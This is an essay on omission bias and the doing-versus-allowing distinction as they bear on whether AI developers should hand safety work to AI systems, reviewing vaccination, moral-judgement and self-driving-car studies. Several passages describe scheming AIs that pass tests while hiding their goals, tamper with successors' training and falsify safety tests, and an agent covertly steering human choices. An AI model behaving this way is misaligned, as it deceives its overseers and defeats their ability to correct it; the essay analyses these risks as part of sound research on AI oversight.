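# Omission bias and the distinction between doing and allowing harm in decisions to trust AI with safety

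## The choice between trusting an AI with safety and withholding that trust

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm that results from not acting, or to choose accordingly, when nothing justifies the difference. Psychologists study it in experiments, many of them about vaccination. Moral philosophers discuss a related idea, the doctrine of doing and allowing, according to which doing harm is, other things equal, harder to justify than allowing it, so that killing a person is worse than failing to save one. Calling the extra weight on action a bias implies that it is a mistake, but people who accept the doctrine think at least some of it is correct.

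Both ideas bear on whether to let AI systems take over the work of keeping AI safe, a decision that the companies building the most capable systems and the governments overseeing them are approaching. They could trust a system that then causes a disaster, or refuse to trust one that would have prevented a disaster. The first disaster would follow from something they did, while the second seems to follow from something they left undone. Does that difference push people towards refusal, and should it?

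### What deferring to an AI means

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, or the state of a system that does so. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and rewards instead of programming goals into them directly, and the resulting behaviour may differ from what they wanted. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, write that the leading companies still lack a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the intended goals.

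A misaligned AI may merely be unreliable. A scheming AI is more dangerous, because it hides its own goals while appearing aligned. It behaves well in tests in order to pass them, so good test results are weak evidence that an AI is not scheming. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish a company's production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

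Deferring to an AI means letting it do safety work and make safety judgements that humans can no longer fully check. Ryan Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines deference as having AIs do "virtually all of the work" in three areas. They develop more capable and aligned successors. They manage risks from outside the project, such as a rival company's misaligned AI, a hostile state or a terrorist with a biological weapon. And they make the strategic decisions, including when to build a more powerful system and when to hold off and spend the time on safety.

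Greenblatt describes a spectrum that runs from control to full deference. Under control, developers treat the AI as though it were a schemer and arrange its work so that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Under full deference, they no longer have control and use and trust the AI for everything. Partial deference lies between the two. A company might let AIs run its alignment research while people keep the strategic decisions, or might trust an AI on some tasks and check it closely on others. Some writers call full or nearly full deference "handoff". Pistillo and colleagues use that word for a broader process, in which companies delegate all of their AI research and development to AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), first the execution, then the reviewing, then the decisions.

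In the kind of full deference Greenblatt wants, the AIs should stay "corrigible" to some group of humans, meaning they follow its orders, tell it the truth and do not interfere when it changes their instructions. People would still decide long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth. The first AIs would not need to be perfect, because part of their job would be to improve the alignment and judgement of their successors. Greenblatt calls the set of starting points from which this improvement would sustain itself the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like this exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how hard it would be to reach.

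Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, calls the full automation of alignment research "a contradiction in terms", since building the AI that will do the research is then the last piece of alignment work that humans do. If that AI is misaligned, nobody can correct it afterwards. Greenblatt's corrigibility requirement partly answers this, because a corrigible AI would let people correct it. But corrigibility is one of the things that people must get right before they defer to the AI.

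### Why people could no longer check the work

The judgement that a new and more powerful AI is safe to build is harder to check than a piece of code, which a programmer can run, because the only direct test is to build the AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers cannot put an AI where it could do serious harm and watch whether it misbehaves, so they have to study substitute situations. Humans face this problem too when they do the research themselves, but the paper argues that handing the research to AIs makes it worse in two ways. The conclusions may rest on far more evidence, with hidden connections between results that look independent, and the arguments for the safety of a superhuman system may be ones that no human can follow. The paper concludes that handing over the research could produce "catastrophically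 misleading" safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to use) even if none of the AIs is scheming.

The volume and speed of AI agents' work also limit human oversight. At Anthropic, a leading AI developer, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the company's figures that humans review about 0.0001% or less of what the agents do there. Requiring a person to sign off on important decisions may help less than one would expect. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, participants whose AI agent had been covertly told to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. A safety committee deciding whether to release a dangerous system might be harder to steer than the trial's participants, but the result still makes a human signature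 weaker evidence that a human made the judgement.

Developers have already begun delegating AI research to AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. By November the ratio had risen to 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. These figures measure effort, which is a poor guide to who is in charge. In the six months before OpenAI's September account, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and people still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Pistillo and colleagues likewise find that decision-making is the least advanced part of the handover. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same trend, with the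 company "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems". The people who decide whether to defer to AI will therefore be deciding how much further to go, and they may pass important points in the process without ever meeting to discuss them.

### The two errors

Whether deferring to an AI goes well depends on its goals and its competence, and the people deciding are uncertain about both. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyzes this uncertainty mathematically and shows that delegating every possible decision to an AI requires near-perfect alignment if its values differ from one's own, and total trust in its beliefs if they match. Trusting an AI with safety work alone requires less, but still some alignment and some competence. In what follows, "trustworthy" means aligned and competent enough that the risk of catastrophe is lower with the AI in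 charge of safety work than with people in charge.

| | The AI is trustworthy | The AI is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Defer** | The AI reduces the risk below what people could achieve | **Misplaced trust:** the AI, or a successor that it builds, causes a catastrophe |
| **Withhold** | **Missed protection:** a catastrophe happens that the AI would have prevented | People avoid the harm that the AI would have done, and still face every other danger |

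Misplaced trust is the easier of the two errors to picture. A scheming AI in charge of safety research could tamper with its successors' training and falsify the tests meant to catch them, so that each generation inherits the last one's misalignment and is more capable of acting on it. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". An AI that isn't scheming can also fail, by misjudging when to build the next system or by producing research with errors nobody notices. Greenblatt thinks that if developers carry on as they are, somewhat more of the risk comes from AIs that are not aligned, wise or competent enough than from schemers. For a careful developer with months to spare, he thinks most of the remaining risk comes from schemers.

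The harm from withholding trust is harder to see. If a rival's AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe, people will blame the rival, even if trustworthy AIs could have developed and shared the methods to prevent it. Nobody will be able to point to the defence that was never built. One reason OpenAI gives for automating research is that it could help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that, during very rapid technological change, some threats may call for decisions faster than any human can make them. He wants AIs eventually to make most high-stakes decisions, far beyond safety work, and much of his case rests on the expectation that they will be wiser and more virtuous than people. His point about speed does not depend on that expectation. Even he would wait for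 strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, and for a period in which they make good decisions where less is at stake.

A company that withholds deference, as in the lower row of the table, keeps safety judgements with humans, but it still has to choose whether to stop building more powerful systems or go on building them. Greenblatt would welcome a slowdown in which people prepared for deference. He worries about a company that puts off the question of deference while continuing to scale up its systems, and he expects a bias in that direction because deferring "sounds scarier than training more powerful AIs". Such a company would still rely on AIs wherever that was profitable, which on his view already carries most of the risk, and it would lack the help on safety that could reduce that risk. A pause also has drawbacks if less careful developers do not join it. For Greenblatt, when to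 defer therefore depends on how the alternatives compare. He writes that with very little time left, it could make sense to defer even to AIs that are probably scheming.

Few of the others would put it that way. Pistillo and colleagues regard the handover itself as a major cause of the danger, and OpenAI concedes that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned AI that improves itself without people. Greenblatt also says that deferring to AI in a rush poses "huge risks" and that gaining more time would be highly preferable. He differs mainly in holding that more time may not be available.

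### Ten per cent against ten per cent

Suppose a developer has to decide this month whether to defer to an AI on safety. In this example, which uses invented numbers, deferring carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI. Withholding deference also carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe, which would be just as bad and affect the same people.

The two figures can come out equal even though the risks behind them have different shapes. Say the developer thinks it 20% likely that the AI is untrustworthy. Deferring to an untrustworthy AI leads to catastrophe 30% of the time, and deferring to a trustworthy one still leaves a 5% chance, because no AI can stop everything. The total risk of deferring is then

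0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10.

If the developer withholds deference, the risk of catastrophe is 10% whatever the AI is like, since nobody is relying on it. If the developer defers, there is a 0.2 probability that its trust is misplaced, which adds 20 percentage points to the risk. If it withholds deference, there is a 0.8 probability that it misses protection that would have reduced the risk by 5 points. The average increase from misplaced trust and the average reduction forgone through missed protection are both 4 points, so a developer that cared only about the chance of catastrophe would have no reason to prefer either option.

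Many people nonetheless feel that deferring is the worse choice. They blame a catastrophe after deference on the developer's decision to give the AI control, but see one after withholding as bad luck that came despite the developer's caution. This feeling fits only part of the risk, because at least four of the ten points of risk on the deferring side come from dangers that would have existed anyway and that even a trustworthy AI failed to stop.

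Someone may refuse to trust an AI with safety even when trusting it and refusing carry the same ten per cent risk of harm. This may be an error of the kind that experiments on omission bias claim to find, in which people give a harm extra weight because it results from an action, and would stop if they saw that nothing else distinguished the two cases. Or it may be a moral insight. A company that puts a dangerous system in charge stands in a different relation to the victims than a company that fails to shield them from somebody else's system, and a calculation that counts only probabilities leaves this out. The person may also not accept that the two choices are otherwise equal. Ten per cent may seem a shakier estimate for an AI that nobody fully understands than for familiar dangers, or deferring to the AI may be harder to undo than a refusal, which the company can reconsider next month.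 Someone who refuses for these last reasons is responding to differences that the puzzle was meant to exclude, not weighing acts against omissions.

Experiments can answer the descriptive question of whether people give more weight to harms that follow from acting, and how much more. They can't settle the normative question of whether people should, since most people could treat the two harms differently and be right to do so. People can also be right that the distinction matters but give it too much weight. Suppose morality justifies counting the risk of deferring to an AI as a quarter worse than the risk of withholding trust, and a safety committee counts it as three times as bad. The committee would be biased, and the bias could lead it to accept a far greater danger than the one it was refusing. Psychologists have studied the descriptive question for more than three decades, almost entirely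 with decisions that have nothing to do with AI.

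## Omission bias: what it is and how strong it is

Psychologists test for omission bias by comparing harm from an act with harm from an omission while keeping everything else the same, including what the person knows, what they intend and how much effort each option takes. If people still treat the two differently, they are responding to whether the harm came from an act or an omission. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, call this response a bias because they assume that acts and omissions are morally equal in such cases. They agree that harmful acts are usually worse than harmful omissions, because people who cause harm usually mean to, while people who fail to prevent it may not have known about it. They argue that people keep applying this rule where the reasons for it no longer hold, as a student might use the formula for the area of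 a parallelogram on a trapezoid.

DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) point out in *The omission strategy* that earlier authors used "omission bias" for both judgements and choices. People judge poisoning a victim to be worse than withholding the antidote, and when they have to choose between a harmful act and a harmful omission, they tend to choose the omission. DeScioli and colleagues propose that people choose omissions because others condemn harmful acts more harshly. The bias can still differ in strength between judgements and choices. A committee deciding whether to defer to an AI makes a choice, while the public looking back on a catastrophe makes a judgement.

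*Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) distinguishes two ways that choices can show the bias. In a tradeoff, two options are about equally good, each better in one respect, and people lean towards the one that takes no action. They may lose very little by doing so. In a reversal, people choose an omission that they know to be more harmful than the act. In a decision on AI safety, one would worry about reversals.

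### The disease and the vaccine

Much of the evidence on choices comes from questions about vaccines, because a vaccine that occasionally kills forces a choice between a small harm from acting and a larger harm from doing nothing. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) told 53 undergraduates that a disease kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine prevents it completely but has side effects that kill some children, not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students gave the highest vaccine death rate they thought the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Anyone who only wanted fewer children to die would accept 9 in 10,000, since the programme would still save one child in 10,000. Only 9% accepted that rate. Another 57% gave a figure between 1 and 8, and 23% would tolerate no risk at all.

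A compulsory vaccination programme saves some children but kills others who would have lived, and a student might object to that without being reluctant to act in general. In their next experiment, Ritov and Baron therefore also asked students to imagine deciding for their own one-year-old, where both risks fall on the same child. The students were just as reluctant to vaccinate. Against a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 children, the highest vaccine risk they would accept averaged 5.458 in 10,000 for their own child and 5.750 for a law covering all children.

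Ritov and Baron modelled these questions on the real vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus. By their figures, it caused a serious, permanent neurological injury once in 310,000 doses, far less damage than whooping cough alone used to do to infants. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues put the question to parents by posting 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against vaccinating children for pertussis. According to Baron and Ritov's summary, mothers who showed omission bias were more likely to resist the vaccine. This links the laboratory answers to a real decision, although the readers of such a magazine are not typical parents. The correlation also doesn't show which came first, because a mother who had already refused the vaccine might answer a hypothetical question in a way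 that fits her refusal.

Jiménez, Tehrani and Mesoudi tested whether omission bias affects how people perceive and remember information about vaccines and found no effect. The Communication Initiative summarises their study in *No Evidence that Omission and Confirmation Biases Affect the Perception and Recall*.

### From a tolerable risk to a weight

The vaccine answers can yield a number, the act–omission weight k. It is the number of units of expected harm by omission that a person treats as equal to one unit of expected harm by action. Suppose a parent counts every death from the vaccine k times and every death from the disease once. The parent will vaccinate as long as

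k × (risk from the vaccine) ≤ (risk from the disease).

At the highest vaccine risk the parent will accept, the two sides are equal, so

k = (risk from the disease) ÷ (highest accepted risk from the vaccine).

A parent who accepts at most 5 deaths in 10,000 from the vaccine, against 10 from the disease, has k = 10 ÷ 5 = 2. A k of 1 means that the person weighs acts and omissions equally, and a k below 1 means that the person prefers harm by action. A parent who accepts no vaccine risk has no finite k, because no reduction in deaths from the disease would be large enough. The averages in the second experiment give a k of about 1.8 for one's own child and 1.7 for the law. A developer with a k of 2 that faces a 10% chance of catastrophe if it doesn't defer to an AI would not defer until the risk of deferring had fallen to 5%.

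The calculation makes k look more precise than it is. A subject who answers in whole numbers and accepts 5 but not 6 could have a k between 1.67 and 2. An average also mixes people who would accept nearly any vaccine that saved lives with people who would accept none.

More seriously, k changes with the question. In a later experiment, Ritov and Baron reversed the question. They told 40 students how many children the vaccine would kill and asked how many the flu would have to kill before they would vaccinate their child. The students could write any number. The last column shows k calculated from their average answers.

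| Deaths from the vaccine, per 100,000 | Average deaths from flu needed before vaccinating, per 100,000 | Implied k |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,584 | about 258 |
| 100 | 4,316 | about 43 |
| 1,000 | 10,693 | about 11 |

The average of 258 may be inflated by a few enormous answers, so the steep fall in k is more informative. People seem to start with a large reluctance to act that depends little on the size of the risk, which makes the implied k highest where the danger from acting is smallest. If they multiplied harms from acting by a fixed number, k would be the same in every row. Because k varies this much with the risk, it is hard to apply a k from flu vaccines to a 10% risk of catastrophe.

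Another case in the second experiment suggests that some of the measured k has nothing to do with causing deaths. Here the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so some vaccinated children would still die of flu. Using it made sense as long as it lowered the death rate at all, yet the highest death rate that students accepted for their own child averaged 7.125 in 10,000, well below the rate of 10 without the vaccine. The formula gives a k of 1.4 for this vaccine, even though it kills nobody. Some students may have misread the question or felt that a vaccine ought to do better. If a similar reluctance also lowered the answers about the vaccine that kills, the extra weight on causing a death is closer to 1.3 (1.83 ÷ 1.40) than to 1.8. This correction is rough, but it shows how much a measured k depends on the baseline.

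### Where the critics say the vaccination studies go wrong

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, doubt that the vaccination studies show an omission bias. They asked 103 undergraduates and 192 non-student adults whether they would vaccinate when the disease and the vaccine carried balanced risks. Anyone with an omission bias (k above 1) should refuse, but a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate. Their further experiments identified problems with the measures in earlier studies and showed how these could make it falsely appear that most people oppose vaccination. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) report in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* that such critics also object to asking people to trade one probability against another, because a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be easier to answer.

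Connolly and Reb also question whether people care about the difference between action and inaction. Their respondents' intentions depended on how much regret they expected to feel if vaccinating, or not vaccinating, turned out badly. Wanting to avoid regret led some to favor vaccinating and others to favor refusing. Few mentioned action or inaction when asked to explain their choices. Connolly and Reb also argue that even if people were reluctant to vaccinate, nobody has made the case that the reluctance would be a bias.

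The complaint about measurement casts more doubt on the size of k than on the existence of the effect. The failing vaccine supports the complaint, since the scale produced apparent reluctance where the act caused no deaths. But the students used the same scale for both vaccines, and ten of them set a lower limit for the vaccine that kills than for the one that fails, while only one did the opposite. A clumsy scale does not explain that difference. The majority in Connolly and Reb's study may also have vaccinated partly because doctors recommend vaccination and most parents accept it. Handing safety judgements to an AI has no similar history of recommendation and acceptance.

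Baron and Ritov replied a year later in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004). They report finding omission bias again with what they consider appropriate methods, but they concede that it comes largely from the difference between causing harm directly and causing it indirectly, and much less from the difference between action and inaction itself. They also found that some people prefer to act. They now argue that omission bias is a concern even if only a substantial minority of people have it. They had already conceded in the 1990 paper that most subjects showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with their finding there that four in five students set their limit below 9. Whether or not most people have the bias, people differ widely in how much weight they give to acting, so a small committee could include nobody with the bias or several people who have it strongly.

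### The tennis dinner

Spranca and colleagues studied judgements with a story about a tennis tournament. John, the best player at his club, is due to play the professional Ivan Lendl in the final and is unlikely to win. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper, which is in the house salad dressing. In one ending, John recommends the dressing and Lendl orders it. In another, Lendl orders it himself and John doesn't warn him. John's aim is the same in both endings, and so is the stomach ache Lendl gets.

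The 57 students who read the story rated how immoral John's behavior was on a hundred-point scale. Thirty-seven (65%) rated his silence as less bad than recommending the dressing, and only one rated it as worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or keeps quiet, and 68% judged the silence less harshly. Among the students who made a distinction, the average gap was about 28 points. Most also wanted John to pay more in damages if he had recommended the dressing.

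Some of that gap may arise because readers suspect that a man who speaks up wants the harm more than one who stays silent. Spranca and colleagues therefore wrote a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it unprompted. Thirty-three of 36 subjects said that John's intentions were the same whether or not he got to speak. Ten of those 33 still judged him worse for speaking, and none judged him worse for staying silent. Those ten are a much smaller share than 65%, but the wording and the response format had also changed.

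One test used a scenario in which nobody intends harm. A mechanic can switch a runaway train from one track to another, and the tracks have different numbers of men working on them. Of 32 subjects, 21 ranked steering the train towards three men as worse than letting it roll towards three men. Ten ranked steering it away from three men and towards two as better than letting it roll towards two, while nine ranked it as worse. So some people exaggerate both the good and the bad in an act, and others rate acts lower even when they save a life. Four subjects thought that letting the train roll towards three men was as good as, or better than, steering it towards two, so the distinction between acting and not acting mattered to them at least as much as the number of men.

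The last of these experiments tested choices rather than judgments. Forty-eight people imagined a patient with an infection that had a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A treatment would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. They rated both options from the position of a doctor, the patient and a public health official. In 13% of the comparisons they preferred to do nothing, although treatment was safer. When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, making treatment riskier, people preferred treatment in only 2% of comparisons. This gap is evidence of a bias in choice, but it is far smaller than the 65% in the tennis story. A company deciding whether to defer to an AI resembles the doctor more than the tennis player, because it does not want the harm.

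### How large the effect is across studies

Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans recruited online, and published their plan before collecting any data. Spranca and colleagues had shown every subject every ending, which invites people to look for a difference, and critics suspected that the effect would disappear without the comparison. Jamison and colleagues instead gave each person only one ending of each story.

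The effect held up: for immorality ratings, the difference between act and omission was a Cohen's d of 0.45 in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. Cohen's d measures the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.45 means that a randomly chosen reader of the harmful act will give a harsher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the omission about 62% of the time. Readers also awarded the victim more compensation after an act than after an omission, with d between 0.40 and 0.53.

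*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) is a preregistered meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, that covers 49 effects in 21 samples from 13 articles. It estimates the overall effect at g = 0.45, where g is a measure closely related to d. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be slight or fairly large. Effects were stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Tests for publication bias, which arises when journals publish positive results and leave out null ones, were mixed, with some sign that it had inflated the published effects. The effect remained after most corrections. There were too few samples to establish when the bias is strong, but it may depend on whether people have a responsible role and whether they decide for themselves or for others.

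An effect of 0.45 can't be converted into a value of k, because it measures how far apart two groups' ratings are. A harsh rating of John doesn't show how many extra deaths the rater would accept to avoid causing one. There is little evidence on the size of k beyond questions about vaccines and other medical risks, and those give values from roughly 1.3 to several hundred, depending on how researchers ask. For a choice about AI, the safest reading is that some people probably do give more weight to harms from acting, but these studies don't show how much more.

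### Why harm from acting weighs more

People who judge acts more harshly than omissions usually explain that an omission does not cause the outcome. Of the 26 subjects who showed the bias in the tennis story and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said that John played a larger causal role when he spoke and that this was a good reason to judge him worse. A subject in one of the vaccine studies wrote, "It would have been my fault if the child died from the vaccine." Spranca and colleagues suggest that such people ask what would have happened had they been absent or ignorant. The disease would have killed the child anyway, so they do not hold themselves responsible for the death. A company that withholds trust from an AI could reason the same way about a disaster caused by a rival's system, since that system would have existed without the company.

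The vaccine experiments support this explanation, because changing who the vaccine kills changes the answers. In one version, the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. The share of students willing to accept the maximum risk rose from 9% to 47%. How directly an act causes harm also matters. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked people about an official who breaks the rules to stop a former alcoholic from getting a liver transplant. He can lower the patient's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20, and the patient loses the liver in both cases. People tended to judge lowering his score as worse, though the effect was smaller than in the 2002 study that the experiment repeated (about 0.46 against 0.70). The 2002 study had also found that omission bias is weaker when the harm is indirect.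 A developer that defers to an AI would cause harm less directly than someone who vaccinates a child, because the harm would come through what the AI then does.

Jamison and colleagues found only a weak link with causation (d between 0.21 and 0.27), perhaps partly because of how they worded their question. They asked whether readers agreed that John "understood that his behavior would affect Ivan", which measures what John foresaw more than what he caused.

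A rival explanation for these judgements is that people see harmful acts as more intentional than harmful omissions. Readers in the replication rated them that way (d = 0.28 for the tennis player and 0.58 for the witness), even though the stories spelled out what each character wanted. People who see only one ending seem to infer some of the motive from the behaviour. Intention cannot be the whole explanation, because a third of Spranca and colleagues' subjects condemned an act more while agreeing that the intention was the same. It explains even less of people's own choices, because a parent deciding on a vaccine knows that they do not want the child to die.

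Anticipated regret is a better explanation of omission bias in choices than in judgements. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors who each end up $1,200 worse off than they could have been, one because he switched his shares and the other because he decided not to. People expected the one who switched to feel worse. Baron and Ritov found the same pattern with 62 students in 1994. About two thirds expected a person whose investment had done worse than the alternative to feel better if he had left it alone than if he had switched. People who foresee this regret have a reason not to act. But Connolly and Reb's respondents sometimes expected more regret from failing to vaccinate, and so they vaccinated.

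In the replication of the tennis and witness stories, readers thought the characters would regret a harmful omission more than a harmful act (d of 0.18 to 0.26). Jamison and colleagues suggest that readers may have pictured John regretting that he had not done more to win. Regret therefore cannot explain why people judged his act more harshly. It may still matter for someone who has to live with a decision, but whether they would regret acting or not acting more depends on which failure they find easier to imagine.

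What is normal in a situation also affects how people react. According to Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory, a bad outcome feels worse when its cause is unusual, and acts seem unusual because it is easier to imagine not doing something one did than doing something one didn't do. In their 2004 reply, Baron and Ritov found a preference for normal behaviour, but it was too small to account for omission bias. Moral rules complicate the comparison, since swapping the act and the omission in a story often changes which of them breaks a rule. *Consequences, norms, and inaction* describes this problem as almost inherent in such experiments.

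Moral rules can push people towards acting as well as against it. In *Protected values and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron studied values that people think nobody should trade off against anything else. In three experiments, people with such values showed more omission bias, as one would expect if the values work as prohibitions on acts. *Protected Values*, a later paper on choices about the environment, found instead that people with strong values tended to prefer acting and to feel a duty to act. The effect of a strong moral commitment seems to depend on whether the person takes it to forbid something or to demand something. A developer committed to protecting people from AI could see that commitment as a prohibition or as a duty to act.

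### Missing information

Missing information adds to the reluctance to act, but only when it concerns the consequences of acting. Ritov and Baron told students that 100 in every 10,000 children were susceptible to death from the vaccine, that no other child was in danger, and that nobody could get the test that would show which children were susceptible. This changed neither the overall risk nor what a parent could do about it. Yet the average vaccine risk that students accepted for their own child fell from 5.458 to 4.350 in 10,000, which raises k from about 1.8 to 2.3. When students were also told that a chemical in the body made certain children vulnerable, which made the missing information more vivid but the vaccine no more dangerous, the accepted risk fell to 3.208 and k rose to about 3.1.

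A risk group for the flu had no such effect. Students who learned that only some children could die of the flu, and that they could not find out whether their child was one of them, accepted an average vaccine risk of 5.458, exactly as before. Not knowing which children were vulnerable worried them when the danger came from the vaccine but not when it came from the flu. Ritov and Baron suggest that ignorance matters to people when they feel responsible for the result, and that those who are reluctant to act do not feel responsible for the results of an omission.

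Reluctance to vaccinate does not seem to come from parents assuming that their child is in the vulnerable group. Ritov and Baron tested this by holding total vaccine deaths at 100 in 100,000 and varying the number of susceptible children. A susceptible child had a 10% chance of dying from the vaccine when there were 1,000 such children and a 1% chance when there were 10,000. People who assumed their child was susceptible should have been far more reluctant to vaccinate when the group was small. But students would vaccinate only once flu deaths reached about the same level in both cases, 7,739 in 100,000 for the small group and 7,287 for the large one, a difference well within chance.

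The decision to trust an AI has a similar structure. Nobody can look inside an AI and see whether it is scheming, so there is a conspicuous gap in what a developer knows about the consequences of deferring to it. If the developer puts the chance that the AI is untrustworthy at 20%, its estimate of the risk of deferring already includes that chance. If it then adds a further penalty because the answer is unknown, but none for what it doesn't know about the dangers of withholding trust, it is doing what the students did. The comparison fails if the developer could learn more by waiting. The students could never get the test, but a few months of research might tell a developer a good deal about its AI, which would be a reason to wait unrelated to omission bias.

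### Omission bias and status quo bias

Status quo bias is a preference for the present state of affairs because it is the present one. Experiments often fail to separate it from omission bias, since keeping things as they are usually takes no action. *Status-quo and omission biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) separates the two with stories in which things change unless somebody objects, so that preserving the status quo takes an action. In one story, an investment manager asks a client whether he would mind having his shares switched to another company. Frank doesn't object, his shares are switched, and he ends up worse off. Henry objects, keeps his old shares, and also ends up worse off. Fourteen of the 20 subjects thought in most of the stories that the person who objected, like Henry, would feel worse, and four leaned the other way.

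In a second experiment, fifty students chose between pairs of similar options, such as two loan schemes that differed in the length of repayment and the share of salary they took. Ritov and Baron varied which option was already in place and, separately, which one a student would get by doing nothing. When they varied only which option required action, 72% of the changes in students' choices favoured the option that took no action. When they varied only which option was already in place, 51% of the changes favoured the existing option, about what chance would produce.

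In the third experiment, students chose freely between two options, then learned that one was in place and would be replaced by the other unless they objected. When their preferred option was in place, they let it be replaced in 27% of cases. When the option they had rejected was in place, they objected and kept it in 10% of cases. Their bias towards doing nothing was stronger than their bias towards keeping things as they were.

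Status quo bias is still real. In the second experiment, both options required an action, yet 62% of the changed choices favoured the existing scheme. Baron and Ritov report in their 1994 paper that Schweitzer found omission bias where neither option was the status quo, and status quo bias where neither option was an omission. Their own experiments also found a preference for the status quo that was independent of omission bias. The two biases are separate, but they usually favour the same option because the present state of affairs usually continues if nobody acts.

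Status quo bias and omission bias may favour opposite choices in decisions about AI. If a company already delegates a growing share of its research to AI agents, it may end up deferring to them on safety unless someone decides to keep those judgements with humans. Status quo bias would then favour keeping humans in charge, while omission bias would favour letting the delegation continue, as Frank let his shares go.

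## Evidence from decisions to rely on machines

No published experiment appears to measure omission bias in decisions to defer to an AI on safety research. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people deciding whether to ride in a self-driving car, blame a doctor for overruling an AI, or hand a task to a computer. In each case, someone gives a machine control over an outcome or declines to, and someone else may be harmed by a mistake. The stakes are far smaller than in AI safety, and a company can learn how safe a car is by counting its crashes, whereas an AI's first serious failure might be irreversible. Any conclusions these studies suggest about trusting an AI with safety therefore rest on analogy.

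### Self-driving cars

Refusing to use self-driving cars can lead to deaths, much as withholding trust from a trustworthy AI can. Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation compared allowing the cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. They estimated that the earlier start would save hundreds of thousands of lives over thirty years, partly because cars in everyday use would gather the data engineers need to improve them.

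Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed Americans in three studies for *How safe is safe enough?* In the first, only 11% were willing to ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. In the third, 1,925 people said how safe a ride-sharing service's driver would have to be, compared with other American drivers, before they would accept a ride. Half answered for a self-driving car and half for a human driver. On average, they wanted the car to be safer than 79% of drivers and the human to be safer than 68%.

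Omission bias cannot explain that gap of 11 points, because the passenger does the same thing in both versions, getting into a car that someone or something else drives. Shariff and colleagues attribute the gap to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person. Omission bias could help explain why people wanted even the human driver to be well above average, but they may also have been comparing the driver with themselves.

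Most people overrate their own driving. In the second study, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers, and respondents who ranked themselves higher also demanded more of a self-driving car. In the third study, the researchers told half the participants about this tendency. Those participants ranked themselves about 12 points lower than the others did and accepted a less safe human driver. Their standard for the self-driving car changed only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Overconfidence therefore seems to explain part of the safety people demand of other drivers, but little of the extra safety they demand of machines.

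To isolate omission bias, researchers would have to compare passengers who must switch the self-driving system on with passengers who must switch it off, with the risks the same for both groups. Nobody appears to have done this with cars.

Shariff and colleagues also describe a finding on betrayal aversion, the especially strong dislike of harm from something that was supposed to protect. In experiments by Koehler and Gershoff, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of being ineffective to one with a 1% chance of being ineffective and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. If an ineffective vaccine and a harmful one are equally bad for the patient, this choice makes sense only if a person gives the harmful one at least a hundred times as much weight. Both options involve taking a vaccine, so a dislike of acting cannot explain the preference. A developer that defers to an AI for safety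 would risk this kind of betrayal, and might be reluctant to defer even if deferring required no action.

### Why people want machines to be several times safer

Surveys in Asia have estimated how much safer people want self-driving cars to be than human drivers, a ratio that resembles the act–omission weight k but measures something different. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people about traffic risks of varying frequency, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. One group judged the risks of human drivers and the other the risks of self-driving cars. The researchers worked out how rare a risk had to be for a given share of each group to accept it. By this measure, people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

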